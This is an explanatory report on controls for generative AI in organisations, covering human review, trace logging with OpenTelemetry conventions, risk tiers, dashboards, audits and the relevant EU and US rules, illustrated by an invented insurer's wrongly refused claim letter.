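# Human review, audit trails and risk dashboards for generative AI in organisations

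## What the controls are and which failures they are meant to catch

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code, images or speech on request. Most systems that organisations use for office work run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. The organisation that uses such a system in its own work is the deployer, and the company that builds or sells it is the provider. These systems make mistakes, some of which harm customers or the deployer. Deployers rely on four controls to notice and correct them: logs of what the system did, human review of its output, dashboards of risk figures, and periodic audits.

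### What generative AI does inside an organisation

Much of the work given to generative AI is drafting. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists client emails, meeting summaries, first versions of research notes and commentary for management reports, as well as code, spreadsheet formulas and database queries. Insurers use it similarly. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still trying it out. Of the reported uses, 64% were back-office tools, such as those that extract data from invoices or draft emails and contracts. The other 36% were customer-facing tools, such as chatbots.

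According to InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says*, the American insurer's 23,000 representatives handle about 50,000 customer messages a day, and AI writes most of them. Claims staff still check the messages for accuracy. The average is roughly two messages per representative per day, which leaves time to read each one carefully. A reviewer with two hundred drafts in the queue has much less time for each.

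An agent carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. It might search a database, edit a file or make a payment, and it uses each result to choose the next step. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of the coding agent Codex, cites evidence that agents move programmers from typing code to delegating the job. For control purposes, agents differ from drafting tools in that a wrong tool call can do harm at once, whereas a wrong draft does none until somebody sends it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists deleted files, leaked private data and unauthorised payments among the possible results.

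For this reason, many deployers have limited what their agents can do on their own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Some teams let the agent read data but not change it. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and answered in 2025, so the figures describe early, fairly careful adopters better than today's typical deployer.

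### The four controls

Accountants and auditors use "control" in a specific sense. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's handbook for public managers, describes control activities as the actions that management establishes to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Graduate School USA's *Preventive and Detective Controls in Federal Award Compliance* makes the usual distinction between preventive controls, which stop a problem before it occurs, and detective controls, which find it afterwards.

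Human review can prevent harm or detect problems afterwards. In human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect, so the reviewer can prevent harm. In sampled review, a person checks a chosen share of outputs, usually after they have gone out. The same employee may do both jobs with the same checklist, but an incorrect letter found in a sample has normally reached the customer already.

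Logs are either trace logs or decision records. A trace log is generated automatically and records the steps the system took on one task, including inputs, model calls, tool calls and outputs. Each timed step is called a span. A decision record covers what people decided about the system or its output, on what grounds and within what limits. Joined in order, these records form an audit trail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events with the people who authorised them. Tamper-evident means that later changes or deletions leave a detectable mark. An audit trail lets people reconstruct what happened, but it does not prevent failures by itself.

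A risk dashboard displays risk indicators, which are numbers that should change when risk changes, each with a threshold for action. One example is the share of letters that customers dispute. Because an indicator is a total or a rate, it can show that something has gone wrong in some of a thousand letters, but not which ones.

An audit is a periodic examination of the AI system and its controls. Internal auditors work for the deployer but not for the team that runs the system. External auditors come from another organisation and test against stated criteria. Both look at samples of output and can ask whether reviewers really review it and whether anyone responds when an indicator crosses its threshold.

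GAO's 2025 revision puts preventive controls first. Where managers cannot prevent a risk during a major change, GAO suggests that they strengthen detective controls or run them more often. Many deployers of generative AI have a reason to rely on detective controls, because reviewing every output would require the labour they bought the system to save, although the law requires human oversight of some systems. Detective controls can still limit the damage if somebody reads the log or dashboard and can act on it. For example, an analyst who spots a fault in the first ten letters can switch the assistant off before the next thousand go out. A log that nobody reads does not stop errors, though it may be useful as evidence in a later legal case.

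### Why ordinary software controls do not carry over unchanged

The deployer of a conventional program can write down the correct output for a given input, test for it, approve the release and keep that version until the next approved change. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) contrasts generative AI with the rule-based bots of earlier office automation, which follow fixed logic. COSO, a committee of American accounting and audit bodies whose internal control framework is widely used, advises deployers to treat the output of generative AI as a claim that needs validation.

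One reason is that the same input can produce different outputs. This can happen even at a temperature of zero, temperature being a setting in many models that governs how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when the same prompts were run repeatedly at zero, about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and about 9% with llama3.1-8b gave distinct outputs. Small changes to the prompt raised the figures to 57% and 27%, and at a temperature of 0.7 almost every run gave a new answer. Those are small, older models, and the percentages will not transfer to current ones. But the cause remains, because, as *M-GATE* (2026) points out, a customer of a hosted model does not control the hardware or how the provider batches requests.

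A model's individual outputs can vary while its overall error rate stays stable. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three runs of GPT-5 on the same 43 software requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96% each time, although the test cases could differ from run to run. Three runs on one task are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a stable error rate. A deployer can measure how often its assistant goes wrong, but it cannot conclude from one correct letter about a claim that the next letter on the same facts will also be correct.

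Errors are also hard to spot. A conventional program often fails visibly, with a crash or an empty field, while a language model tends to write wrong sentences in the same confident style as correct ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In EIOPA's survey, insurers named inaccurate outputs ("hallucinations") more often than any other risk.

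Some outputs, such as a letter explaining a refusal, have many acceptable versions, so reviewers cannot check them against a single correct answer as they could a refund amount. Teams in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, started from qualities they called "fluffy" and had to work out what they were measuring. They relied heavily on human judgment, as did 74% of the respondents to the evaluation question in Pan and colleagues' survey. Errors can also take time to discover. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, and the team learns of errors only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients.

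Finally, the deployer may not control when the system changes. Insurers told EIOPA that they depend heavily on outside suppliers, and COSO warns that performance can shift when a supplier releases an update. Pan and colleagues found teams whose prompts and tests fitted one model so closely that an upgrade broke the workflow, and at least one team had to keep the old model running beside the new one. A test report from March is therefore weak evidence about a system whose provider changed the model in April. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives a related reason to keep measuring after release: earlier tests mostly take place in controlled conditions that cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

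### One wrong letter at an invented insurer

The insurer in this example and all its figures are invented. It uses an assistant that drafts 10,000 claim letters a month. Of these, 200 (2%) contain a material error, meaning one serious enough that nobody should use the letter as drafted. The insurer also runs a refund assistant, an agent that issues small refunds through the payment system.

A customer's pipe bursts, and she claims £1,400 for hiring drying equipment. Her current policy covers this, but last year's did not, and someone has left last year's wording in the document store searched by the AI assistant that drafts letters. The assistant retrieves the old wording and drafts a polite refusal that cites a clause number.

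A claims handler must approve the draft, and her review is the best chance to stop the error. The name, claim number and amount are correct, but the clause number, though real, is from the wrong year's policy. To catch this, she would have to open the current policy in another program. She approves the letter and it goes out.

The trace log now holds everything an investigator would need, including a span that records the document search and the name and date of the file it returned. Staff at this insurer open the logs only after a complaint, so nobody has seen this record. An engineer could have used the same data for a preventive control by writing a rule that compares the date of the retrieved wording with the start date of the policy, which would have let the software hold the letter back.

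The letter does not show up on the dashboard. Suppose one in twenty customers who receive a wrong letter complains within the month. The usual 200 wrong letters then produce about 10 complaints. Even if the outdated file made another 100 letters wrong, complaints would rise only to about 15, which could easily be chance. A narrower indicator, the share of letters based on an out-of-date policy, would work better because it would rise from zero to 1%.

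At the end of the quarter, the internal auditors draw 50 letters at random from 30,000. The chance that they draw this one is 1 in 600. If 2% of the letters are wrong, the chance that they draw at least one wrong letter is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, though they still have to recognise the error. They may also discover that nobody is responsible for removing old policies from the document store, which would be more useful than finding any single wrong letter. By then the customer has paid the £1,400 herself, and she has no reason to complain because she believes the refusal.

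There is less time to catch the refund assistant's mistakes. If it pays the wrong amount, the money leaves within seconds unless a control holds the payment, and an organisation that finds the error later has to ask for the money back. Complaints are a poor signal here too, because a customer who receives too much has little reason to report it.

### What a control needs in order to work

The letter got through even though the insurer had all four controls in place. A control corrects an error only if five things all happen.

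1. *Record.* The facts must exist in a form that somebody can find. Ojewale and colleagues observe that in many deployments the information lies scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.
2. *Notice.* A person or a program must pick out the error from among the correct outputs. In live review at scale this is difficult, and Rao and colleagues cite the concern that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of the work.
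3. *Understand.* Somebody must work out what went wrong and how far it extends. A slip in one draft calls for a corrected letter; an outdated file calls for a search through every letter that drew on it. With agents this can be hard, and Mitchell and colleagues note that the reason an agent chose a particular tool may be impossible to establish in practice.
4. *Have authority.* The person who understands the problem must be able to stop the letter, switch off the assistant or get the file removed, or must be able to reach someone who can. COSO asks for a named owner of each system with the authority to make changes as well as accountability for the results.
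5. *Act in time.* The correction must come before the harm, or at least before more of it. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

The chain applies both to a reviewer at a screen, who may have seconds, and to an auditor with a sample, who may have months. If each of the five links held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Effort should therefore go to the weakest link. The invented insurer's log was already complete, so more detailed logging would not have helped the customer with the burst pipe, but showing the current policy beside the draft might have.

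## Deciding which systems need which controls

A deployer's first task is to list every use of AI in the organisation and name an owner for each, because it cannot control systems it does not know about. It can then decide how much control each use needs and find out which laws apply.

### Listing every use and naming an owner

The list, often called an inventory, works best with one entry per use rather than one per product. The same assistant might summarise meetings for the sales team and draft dismissal letters for the personnel department, and a mistake in a dismissal letter could do far more damage. Each entry should give the task, the staff who use the system, the provider and model, the data the system can read, the actions it can take, and the people an error would hurt.

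Systems that the organisation bought or built as AI are easy to find because they have contracts and budgets. AI features inside other software are harder to find, since a supplier can add a drafting button to a payroll program in a routine update, long after the organisation finished its checks. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, recommends that firms ask how their vendors use generative AI as part of normal vendor checks. A clause that obliges the supplier to announce new AI features would save the organisation from asking repeatedly.

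Unapproved uses are the hardest to find. Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* describes a hypothetical compliance officer at a brokerage who uses his personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure. The firm adopts the draft, which lacks some key elements. When FINRA asks who wrote it, the officer admits that he kept neither his prompts nor the answers. The firm could not have logged or sampled this use because it did not know about it.

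Expense claims for subscriptions and network records of visits to AI websites will reveal some unapproved use. Surveying staff with a promise not to punish them will reveal more, including use on personal phones. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that cautious firms restrict business use to approved services that store prompts and responses. This rule is easier to enforce if the approved service is good enough that staff have little reason to use another.

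Surveys of AI adoption do not show how complete these lists are, because a firm can report only the uses it knows about. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The same limit applies to EIOPA's finding that nearly two-thirds of insurers use the technology.

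A deployer can use a method ecologists use to count fish to estimate how many AI uses it has missed. Suppose the invented insurer's staff survey finds 40 uses, a separate search of network and expense records finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The survey found two-thirds of the uses in the records (20 of 30). If it also found two-thirds of all uses, the total is 60. The two searches together found 50, so about 10 are still missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but staff who hide a tool from the survey probably also keep it off the company network, so the true number missing is likely to be larger.

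Each entry then needs a person as its owner, rather than a committee or "the IT department". The bank BNY has 134 "digital employees", AI agents with their own login credentials, and each has a human manager responsible for training and quality control, according to *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026). But *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI.

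### Sorting uses into tiers

A deployer that applied every control to every use would waste most of its reviewers' time on trivial output. Tiers direct the effort to where errors do most harm. One workable method scores each use from 1 to 3 on four questions:

1. *How severe is one error?* A nuisance or a small sum scores 1, a painful but recoverable loss scores 2, and damage to someone's health, livelihood, home or basic rights scores 3.
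2. *Can the organisation reverse it?* An error that is easy to undo scores 1. One that will probably stand scores 3, even if the only reason is that the victim will not know to complain.
3. *How many people can one fault reach before somebody notices?* A handful scores 1, dozens score 2, and a hundred or more score 3.
4. *How much time is there to intervene?* An output that waits for a person scores 1, one that takes effect within hours scores 2, and one that takes effect within seconds scores 3.

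A system's tier is its severity score, raised by one if at least two of the other answers score 3, up to a maximum of 3. The table applies this rule to the fictional insurer's letter assistant, its refund agent, and a search tool that answers staff questions from the company's documents.

| Use (invented) | Severity | Reversibility | People reached | Time | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim letters | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
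| Refund agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Internal search | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The letters score 3 on reversibility because a customer who believes a wrong refusal, as in the burst pipe case, never asks the insurer to correct it.

A simple average would be a poor substitute for this rule. It would give the letters and the refunds the same score, 2.25. A use that could lead to someone losing their home but scored 1 on everything else would average 1.5, ranking it below small refunds.

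The four questions resemble the factors that the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the high-risk list in the EU AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that these factors, set out in Article 7, include the intensity of the harm, the number of people affected, how easily someone can reverse the outcome, and whether a person can override the system. The scores and cut-offs above are a convention, and a deployer should adjust them to its business. They also leave out the probability of an error, which is half of the Act's definition of risk. The deployer usually has no reliable figure for this before launch, but it can change the controls once it has measured the error rate.

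Each tier keeps the controls of the tier below and adds to them:

- Tier 1 gets an inventory entry, an owner, a basic trace log, a way for staff to report bad answers, and a yearly check that the use has not changed.
- Tier 2 adds limits in the software on what the system can do, sampled review, at least one risk indicator with a threshold, and a named person who can switch the system off at any hour.
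- Tier 3 adds human-in-the-loop review, regular tests of how many errors the reviewers catch, a full audit trail, and a yearly internal audit.

Human review before sending suits the letters, but it would defeat the purpose of the refund agent, so the organisation has to rely mainly on software limits there. Suppose the agent pays 2,000 refunds a month, averaging £20 and never more than £50, which comes to about £1,300 a day. A daily limit of £2,000 would leave room for busy days, and a fault that nobody noticed over a three-day weekend could cost at most £6,000. FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents would be stricter. According to Almazora, they include no access to payment systems, narrow access elsewhere, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut the agent down.

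Scoring each system separately can miss a fault that several systems share. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written with two other US bank regulators, advises banks to assess risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because several models may depend on the same data. At the insurer, the search tool and the letter assistant read the same document store. If a claims handler used the search tool to check a doubtful letter, both could give last year's policy wording.

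### What the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act sets its own risk tiers, which apply whatever score the deployer gives a system. Its duties on logging and human oversight cover only "high-risk" systems, which Article 6 divides into two groups. The first is AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, where the product already falls under EU safety law and needs an outside assessment. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act also covers deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it.

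Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime, including events that help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in operation. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

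Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but for most systems the article does not require a person to approve every output. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

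Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a deployer that uses a hosted system should settle in the contract who keeps the logs and how the deployer can get them.

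Article 26 contains most of the deployer's other duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already bind them.

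These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Many older summaries still give the original Annex III date of 2 August 2026. An Annex III system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

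### Why many office uses fall outside these duties

Most AI drafting, searching and summarising is neither part of a regulated product nor on the Annex III list. The list's insurance entry, as adopted in 2024, covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It therefore covers an insurer's use of AI to price life cover, but not its use of AI to draft a letter about a burst pipe.

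Article 6 also exempts some systems within the listed areas if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An exempt system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. For example, a tool that corrects the grammar of a finished staff appraisal might qualify. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must document why it considers the system exempt.

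Some duties also apply to ordinary office systems. All deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the 2026 amendments removed the stricter duty to ensure that understanding. The Act's transparency rules have generally applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Steptoe notes. They include a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, which would matter if the refund agent chatted with customers.

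The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies alongside the Act but has no high-risk list. Article 22, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The article applies whatever technology is used, including generative AI. The European Commission proposed a rewording in November 2025, so deployers should check which version is in force.

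At the invented insurer, a small refund would rarely have a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply, but refusing a £1,400 claim could. Under the insurer's procedure, a claims handler makes that decision. However, European data protection authorities have long held that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22. If handlers approve refusals without looking at the policy, the insurer's legal position is weaker than it appears from the procedure.

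### US rules for banks and brokerage firms

American bank regulators exclude generative and agentic AI from their main guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. A footnote describes these systems as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance, which replaced a 2011 version in April 2026, covers quantitative methods such as credit scoring. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, adds that the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

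Banks are still expected to have controls for generative AI. Under the same footnote, a bank's existing risk management should determine the controls for excluded tools. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell interprets this to mean that the general expectations for banks still apply to those tools. The regulators also announced a request for information on banks' use of generative AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published on 9 July, still described that request as planned.

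FINRA's existing rules for brokerage firms cover generative AI, since its *GenAI* guidance treats them as technologically neutral. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business, and a firm that uses generative AI in that system may need to consider the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA also suggests, but does not require, storing prompts and outputs, tracking which model version was used and when, and having people check outputs for errors. A firm that ignored all these suggestions would find it harder to show that its supervision was reasonable.

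The rules on records are less settled. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokerage firms to preserve communications that relate to their "business as such". Plyler (2025) explains that a chatbot's messages to customers can fall under these requirements. It is unclear whether an employee's prompts to an internal assistant do too. As of August 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had set a retention rule specific to AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026).

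Diamond and Sheridan give arguments for and against retaining prompts. One argument against is that a prompt resembles a search query or a spreadsheet command, which firms do not normally keep as communications. Another is that a prompt about compliance might not concern the "business as such", which is trading securities. In favour of retention, the prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may read it, and the exchange can show how carefully the firm prepared a policy. The "business as such" argument looks like the weaker of the two against retention, because a brokerage that made a version of it about text messages lost in federal court in February 2026.

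Saurack reports that lawyers are telling firms to treat prompts and outputs as business records, which generally means keeping them for at least three years. That is sensible for work that involves customers or supervision, because a firm cannot recreate a deleted log if regulators later decide it was a record. The SEC is also considering amendments to its recordkeeping requirements for brokers, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*.

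### When a use drifts into a higher tier

Assigning a system to a tier assumes that it has a stable purpose, which a general assistant lacks. Staff can use the same chat window to tidy up meeting notes and to decide whether a customer gets paid. A tier based on the use the deployer had in mind when it approved the tool may therefore have little to do with how people use it six months later.

The invented insurer put its search tool in tier 1 because staff used it to find documents. Some claims handlers then started pasting in customers' claims, asking whether the policy covered them, and copying the answers into refusals. The tool was now influencing the same decisions as the letter assistant, but with none of the tier 3 controls. No technical approval process would have detected this, because nobody had changed the software.

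Drift can also change the deployer's legal position. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that changes the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the much heavier duties of a provider. This could happen to an employer if a personnel manager starts ranking job applicants with the office AI assistant. If the original provider had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, it would not have to hand over the technical documentation that the employer would then need.

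The usual reply is that the tier should be assigned to the use, and that the deployer should recheck actual use from the logs. The bank guidance supports this approach for the models it covers. It suggests that banks monitor models they consider immaterial for conditions that would make them material. When banks extend a model beyond its original purpose, it suggests that they consider further analysis and review the controls. For a general assistant, the owner can sample prompts each quarter, sort them by task and compare the result with the inventory. A new data source, a new group of users or a new ability to take actions should also trigger a recheck.

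Sampling finds common drift more easily than rare drift. Suppose staff send the insurer's search tool 20,000 queries a month and 1% of them are about whether a claim is covered. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of these (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the share is only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, although that still means 20 customers a month. A program that searches every query for claim numbers would find many of these rare cases with little work.

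The reply works only where there are logs, so it doesn't cover personal accounts. Even a complete log may not show the stakes, because a request to summarise a file looks the same whether the reader is curious or about to dismiss someone. A quarterly check can also come three months after the first bad decision. The deployer should therefore also restrict what a low-tier tool can reach. If the insurer configured its search tool to reject text containing a claim number and send the handler to the claims system, it would prevent most of this drift.

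## Logging what the system did

Every tier in the scheme above includes a trace log, but common logging tools omit by default many facts that an investigator later needs. The deployer therefore has to decide what to record before the system goes live, because it cannot add the missing records afterwards.

### The twelve spans behind one letter

The logging software gives every span, or timed step, in a task the same trace number and records which span started which, so a viewer can draw the task as a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows such a tree for a coding assistant. The top span covers the whole run, and each span beneath it covers one model call or one use of a tool.

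At the invented insurer, the wrong refusal to the customer with the burst pipe left twelve spans:

| No. | Time | Span | What happened (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:02 | Request | The claims handler asks for a letter about the drying equipment |
| 2 | 10:14:02 | Retrieval | The application fetches the claim file |
| 3 | 10:14:03 | Model call | The model returns a request to search the policy wordings |
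| 4 | 10:14:06 | Tool call | The application runs the search |
| 5 | 10:14:06 | Retrieval | The document store returns last year's wording |
| 6 | 10:14:07 | Model call | The model returns a request for the refusal template |
| 7 | 10:14:10 | Tool call | The application fetches the template |
| 8 | 10:14:11 | Model call | The model writes the draft |
| 9 | 10:14:19 | Tool call | The application saves the draft in the claims system |
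| 10 | 10:14:20 | Automated check | Name, claim number and amount match the claim file: pass |
| 11 | 10:14:20 | Automated check | The clause number exists in the retrieved wording: pass |
| 12 | 11:32:45 | Release | The claims system sends the letter after the handler approves it |

The model only produces text, so to search or save something, it outputs the name of a tool and the arguments for it. The application then runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt, so model calls and tool calls alternate in the log. They need separate spans because the application might not run a tool that the model named.

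The error starts at span 5. The clause check at span 11 still passes because it looks for the clause in the wording the search returned, not the wording that applied to the customer.

The release comes 78 minutes after the draft, when the program that wrote the draft has already finished, so the insurer has to save the trace number with the draft and pass it to the software that sends the letter. Otherwise the records of drafting and sending are not linked, and nobody can start from a posted letter and find the trace of how it was written. The decision record that holds the handler's approval should carry the same number.

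### What each span should contain

| Field | Spans | Value for the burst pipe letter (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end time | All | 10:14:06.21 to 10:14:06.54 for the policy search |
| User | Request, release | Handler 0417 |
| Agent and its version | Request | Letter assistant, 3.2 |
| Model requested, and model that answered | Model calls | "drafter"; "drafter, 14 September 2026" |
| Prompt template and version | Model calls | Refusal letter, version 18 |
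| Settings | Model calls | Temperature 0.2, at most 1,500 tokens |
| Full input | Model calls | Instructions, claim file, policy wording |
| Retrieved documents | Retrievals | Home policy wording, 2025 edition |
| Tool arguments and results | Tool calls | Search for "drying equipment hire"; one document found |
| Output | Model calls, checks | The text of the draft; "pass" |

The log needs both the model name the deployer requested and the dated version that responded, because deployers often request a model by a general name and the provider chooses the version. If the provider switches versions in mid-September, the dated name shows which letters were written before the switch and which were written after.

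A prompt template is the fixed text that the application wraps around each case. An edit to the template changes every letter written afterwards, and an investigator can use the version number to connect a rise in errors with that edit.

If staff can later replace a retrieved document and keep the file name, the insurer should log the name along with either the edition or a fingerprint that software calculates from the file's contents.

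The user field should identify the handler who made the request. If the application sends every request to the provider through one shared account, as many do, the provider's records will show a single user for the whole claims department.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies formats and software for collecting traces, and many commercial monitoring products can read its data. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the fields in a span. If the insurer's letter assistant and refund agent both follow them, one query can search both logs, even if different suppliers built the systems.

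OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes the agent span, which covers one run of an agent and carries the agent's name, ID and version where they are available. The spans beneath it appear in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*:

- A model span holds the provider, the two model names, settings such as temperature, the reason the model stopped, and the number of tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write.
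- A tool span holds the name of the tool and an ID for the call.
- A retrieval span identifies the data source that the application searched.

The model span has no field for the prompt template's version or the employee who made the request, so the insurer would have to add both. It would also have to define its own span for the release of a letter. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) describes a standard event for automated checks that carries a score, a label and an explanation.

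These conventions are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry moved them into their own repository in June 2026, and according to Wang it had no official release by 21 August. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported on 4 December that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means field names can change. The two OpenTelemetry documents above predate the move, so a deployer should check the details against the new repository.

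Names have changed before, as when the provider field went from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026). A dashboard that counts model calls by the old name would show zero after such an update, and staff could mistake this for a lack of use. To prevent this, OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing logging code to keep the old names unless the user asks for the new ones. As a result, two systems in one organisation can use different names for the same thing. Holloran advises developers to stay on a fixed version and to avoid dashboards whose field names they cannot easily change.

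Even fields with the same name can mean different things. Holloran notes that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text cached from an earlier call, whereas Anthropic's leaves it out. A developer who copies both numbers into the same field will make heavily cached Anthropic calls look almost free. OpenTelemetry also lets logging code fill the provider field with a best guess, which can be wrong when one company's service passes requests on to another company's model.

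For an investigator, the most important rule in OpenTelemetry's conventions is that recording content is opt-in. Unless the deployer changes the settings, the log omits instructions, prompts, outputs, tool arguments, tool results, search queries and the lists of documents that searches returned. OpenTelemetry explains that such content is often sensitive, that it takes up space, and that an organisation may need to give fewer people access to it than to ordinary technical data.

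### What an investigator cannot answer without the content

Suppose the insurer had left the default in place. Its log for the burst pipe letter would show that the assistant ran at 10:14, searched one data source, called the model three times and finished normally. The log for a correct letter would look the same. An investigator could not use it to answer any of these questions:

- Which policy wording did the search return?
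- What did the handler type? "Is this claim covered?" and "Draft a refusal" would point to different causes.
- What did the draft contain before the handler edited it? The claims system may keep only the final letter.
- Did a sentence in the customer's own email or attachment change the result?
- How much did the refund agent tell the payment system to pay, and to whom?

Content missing from the log also makes it harder to find other people affected by the same error. In the invented example, the outdated file made another 100 letters wrong in one month. If the log lists the documents retrieved for each letter, a query finds those 100 in seconds, and a person can recheck them in about eight hours at five minutes each. Without that list, someone would have to recheck all of the month's 10,000 letters, which would take 833 hours.

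Some organisations also lose traces by sampling. Engineers need only a fraction of a service's traces to tell whether it is slow, so monitoring software often discards the rest. If the insurer kept a random 10% of its traces, it would have records for only about 30 of the month's 300 wrong letters. It should therefore keep every trace for tier 3 uses and for any agent that can spend money.

OpenTelemetry describes two ways to record content for deployers who opt in. They can put the text directly on the spans, which suits test systems, or systems whose log storage meets the privacy rules. For live systems with sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry recommends saving the text in a separate store and putting a reference to it on the span. The insurer could then let engineers see timings and errors but allow only investigators and a few managers to open the letters. OpenTelemetry also recommends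 running the code that saves the text for every call, even if sampling will discard the call's trace. It does not yet define a common format for the reference, so each deployer has to choose one.

Storing text on spans can also lose part of it, because many monitoring products limit the size of a field and long prompts can exceed the limit. If the policy wording comes last in a prompt and the software cuts it off, the log looks complete but lacks the most important passage. Before launch, the insurer can check for this by sending a long test claim through the assistant and comparing the stored prompt with the original.

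Logging code can also fail without anyone noticing, for instance by dropping spans when its queue is full. The insurer could check for this each month by comparing the number of letters posted with the number of complete traces. If it posted 10,000 letters and has 9,640 complete traces, it could not properly investigate the other 360 letters.

### How much storage the log needs

At 12 spans a letter and 8 KB a span, logging 10,000 letters a month takes 10,000 × 12 × 8 KB = 960,000 KB, or about 1 GB. A year's log would take up about 12 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

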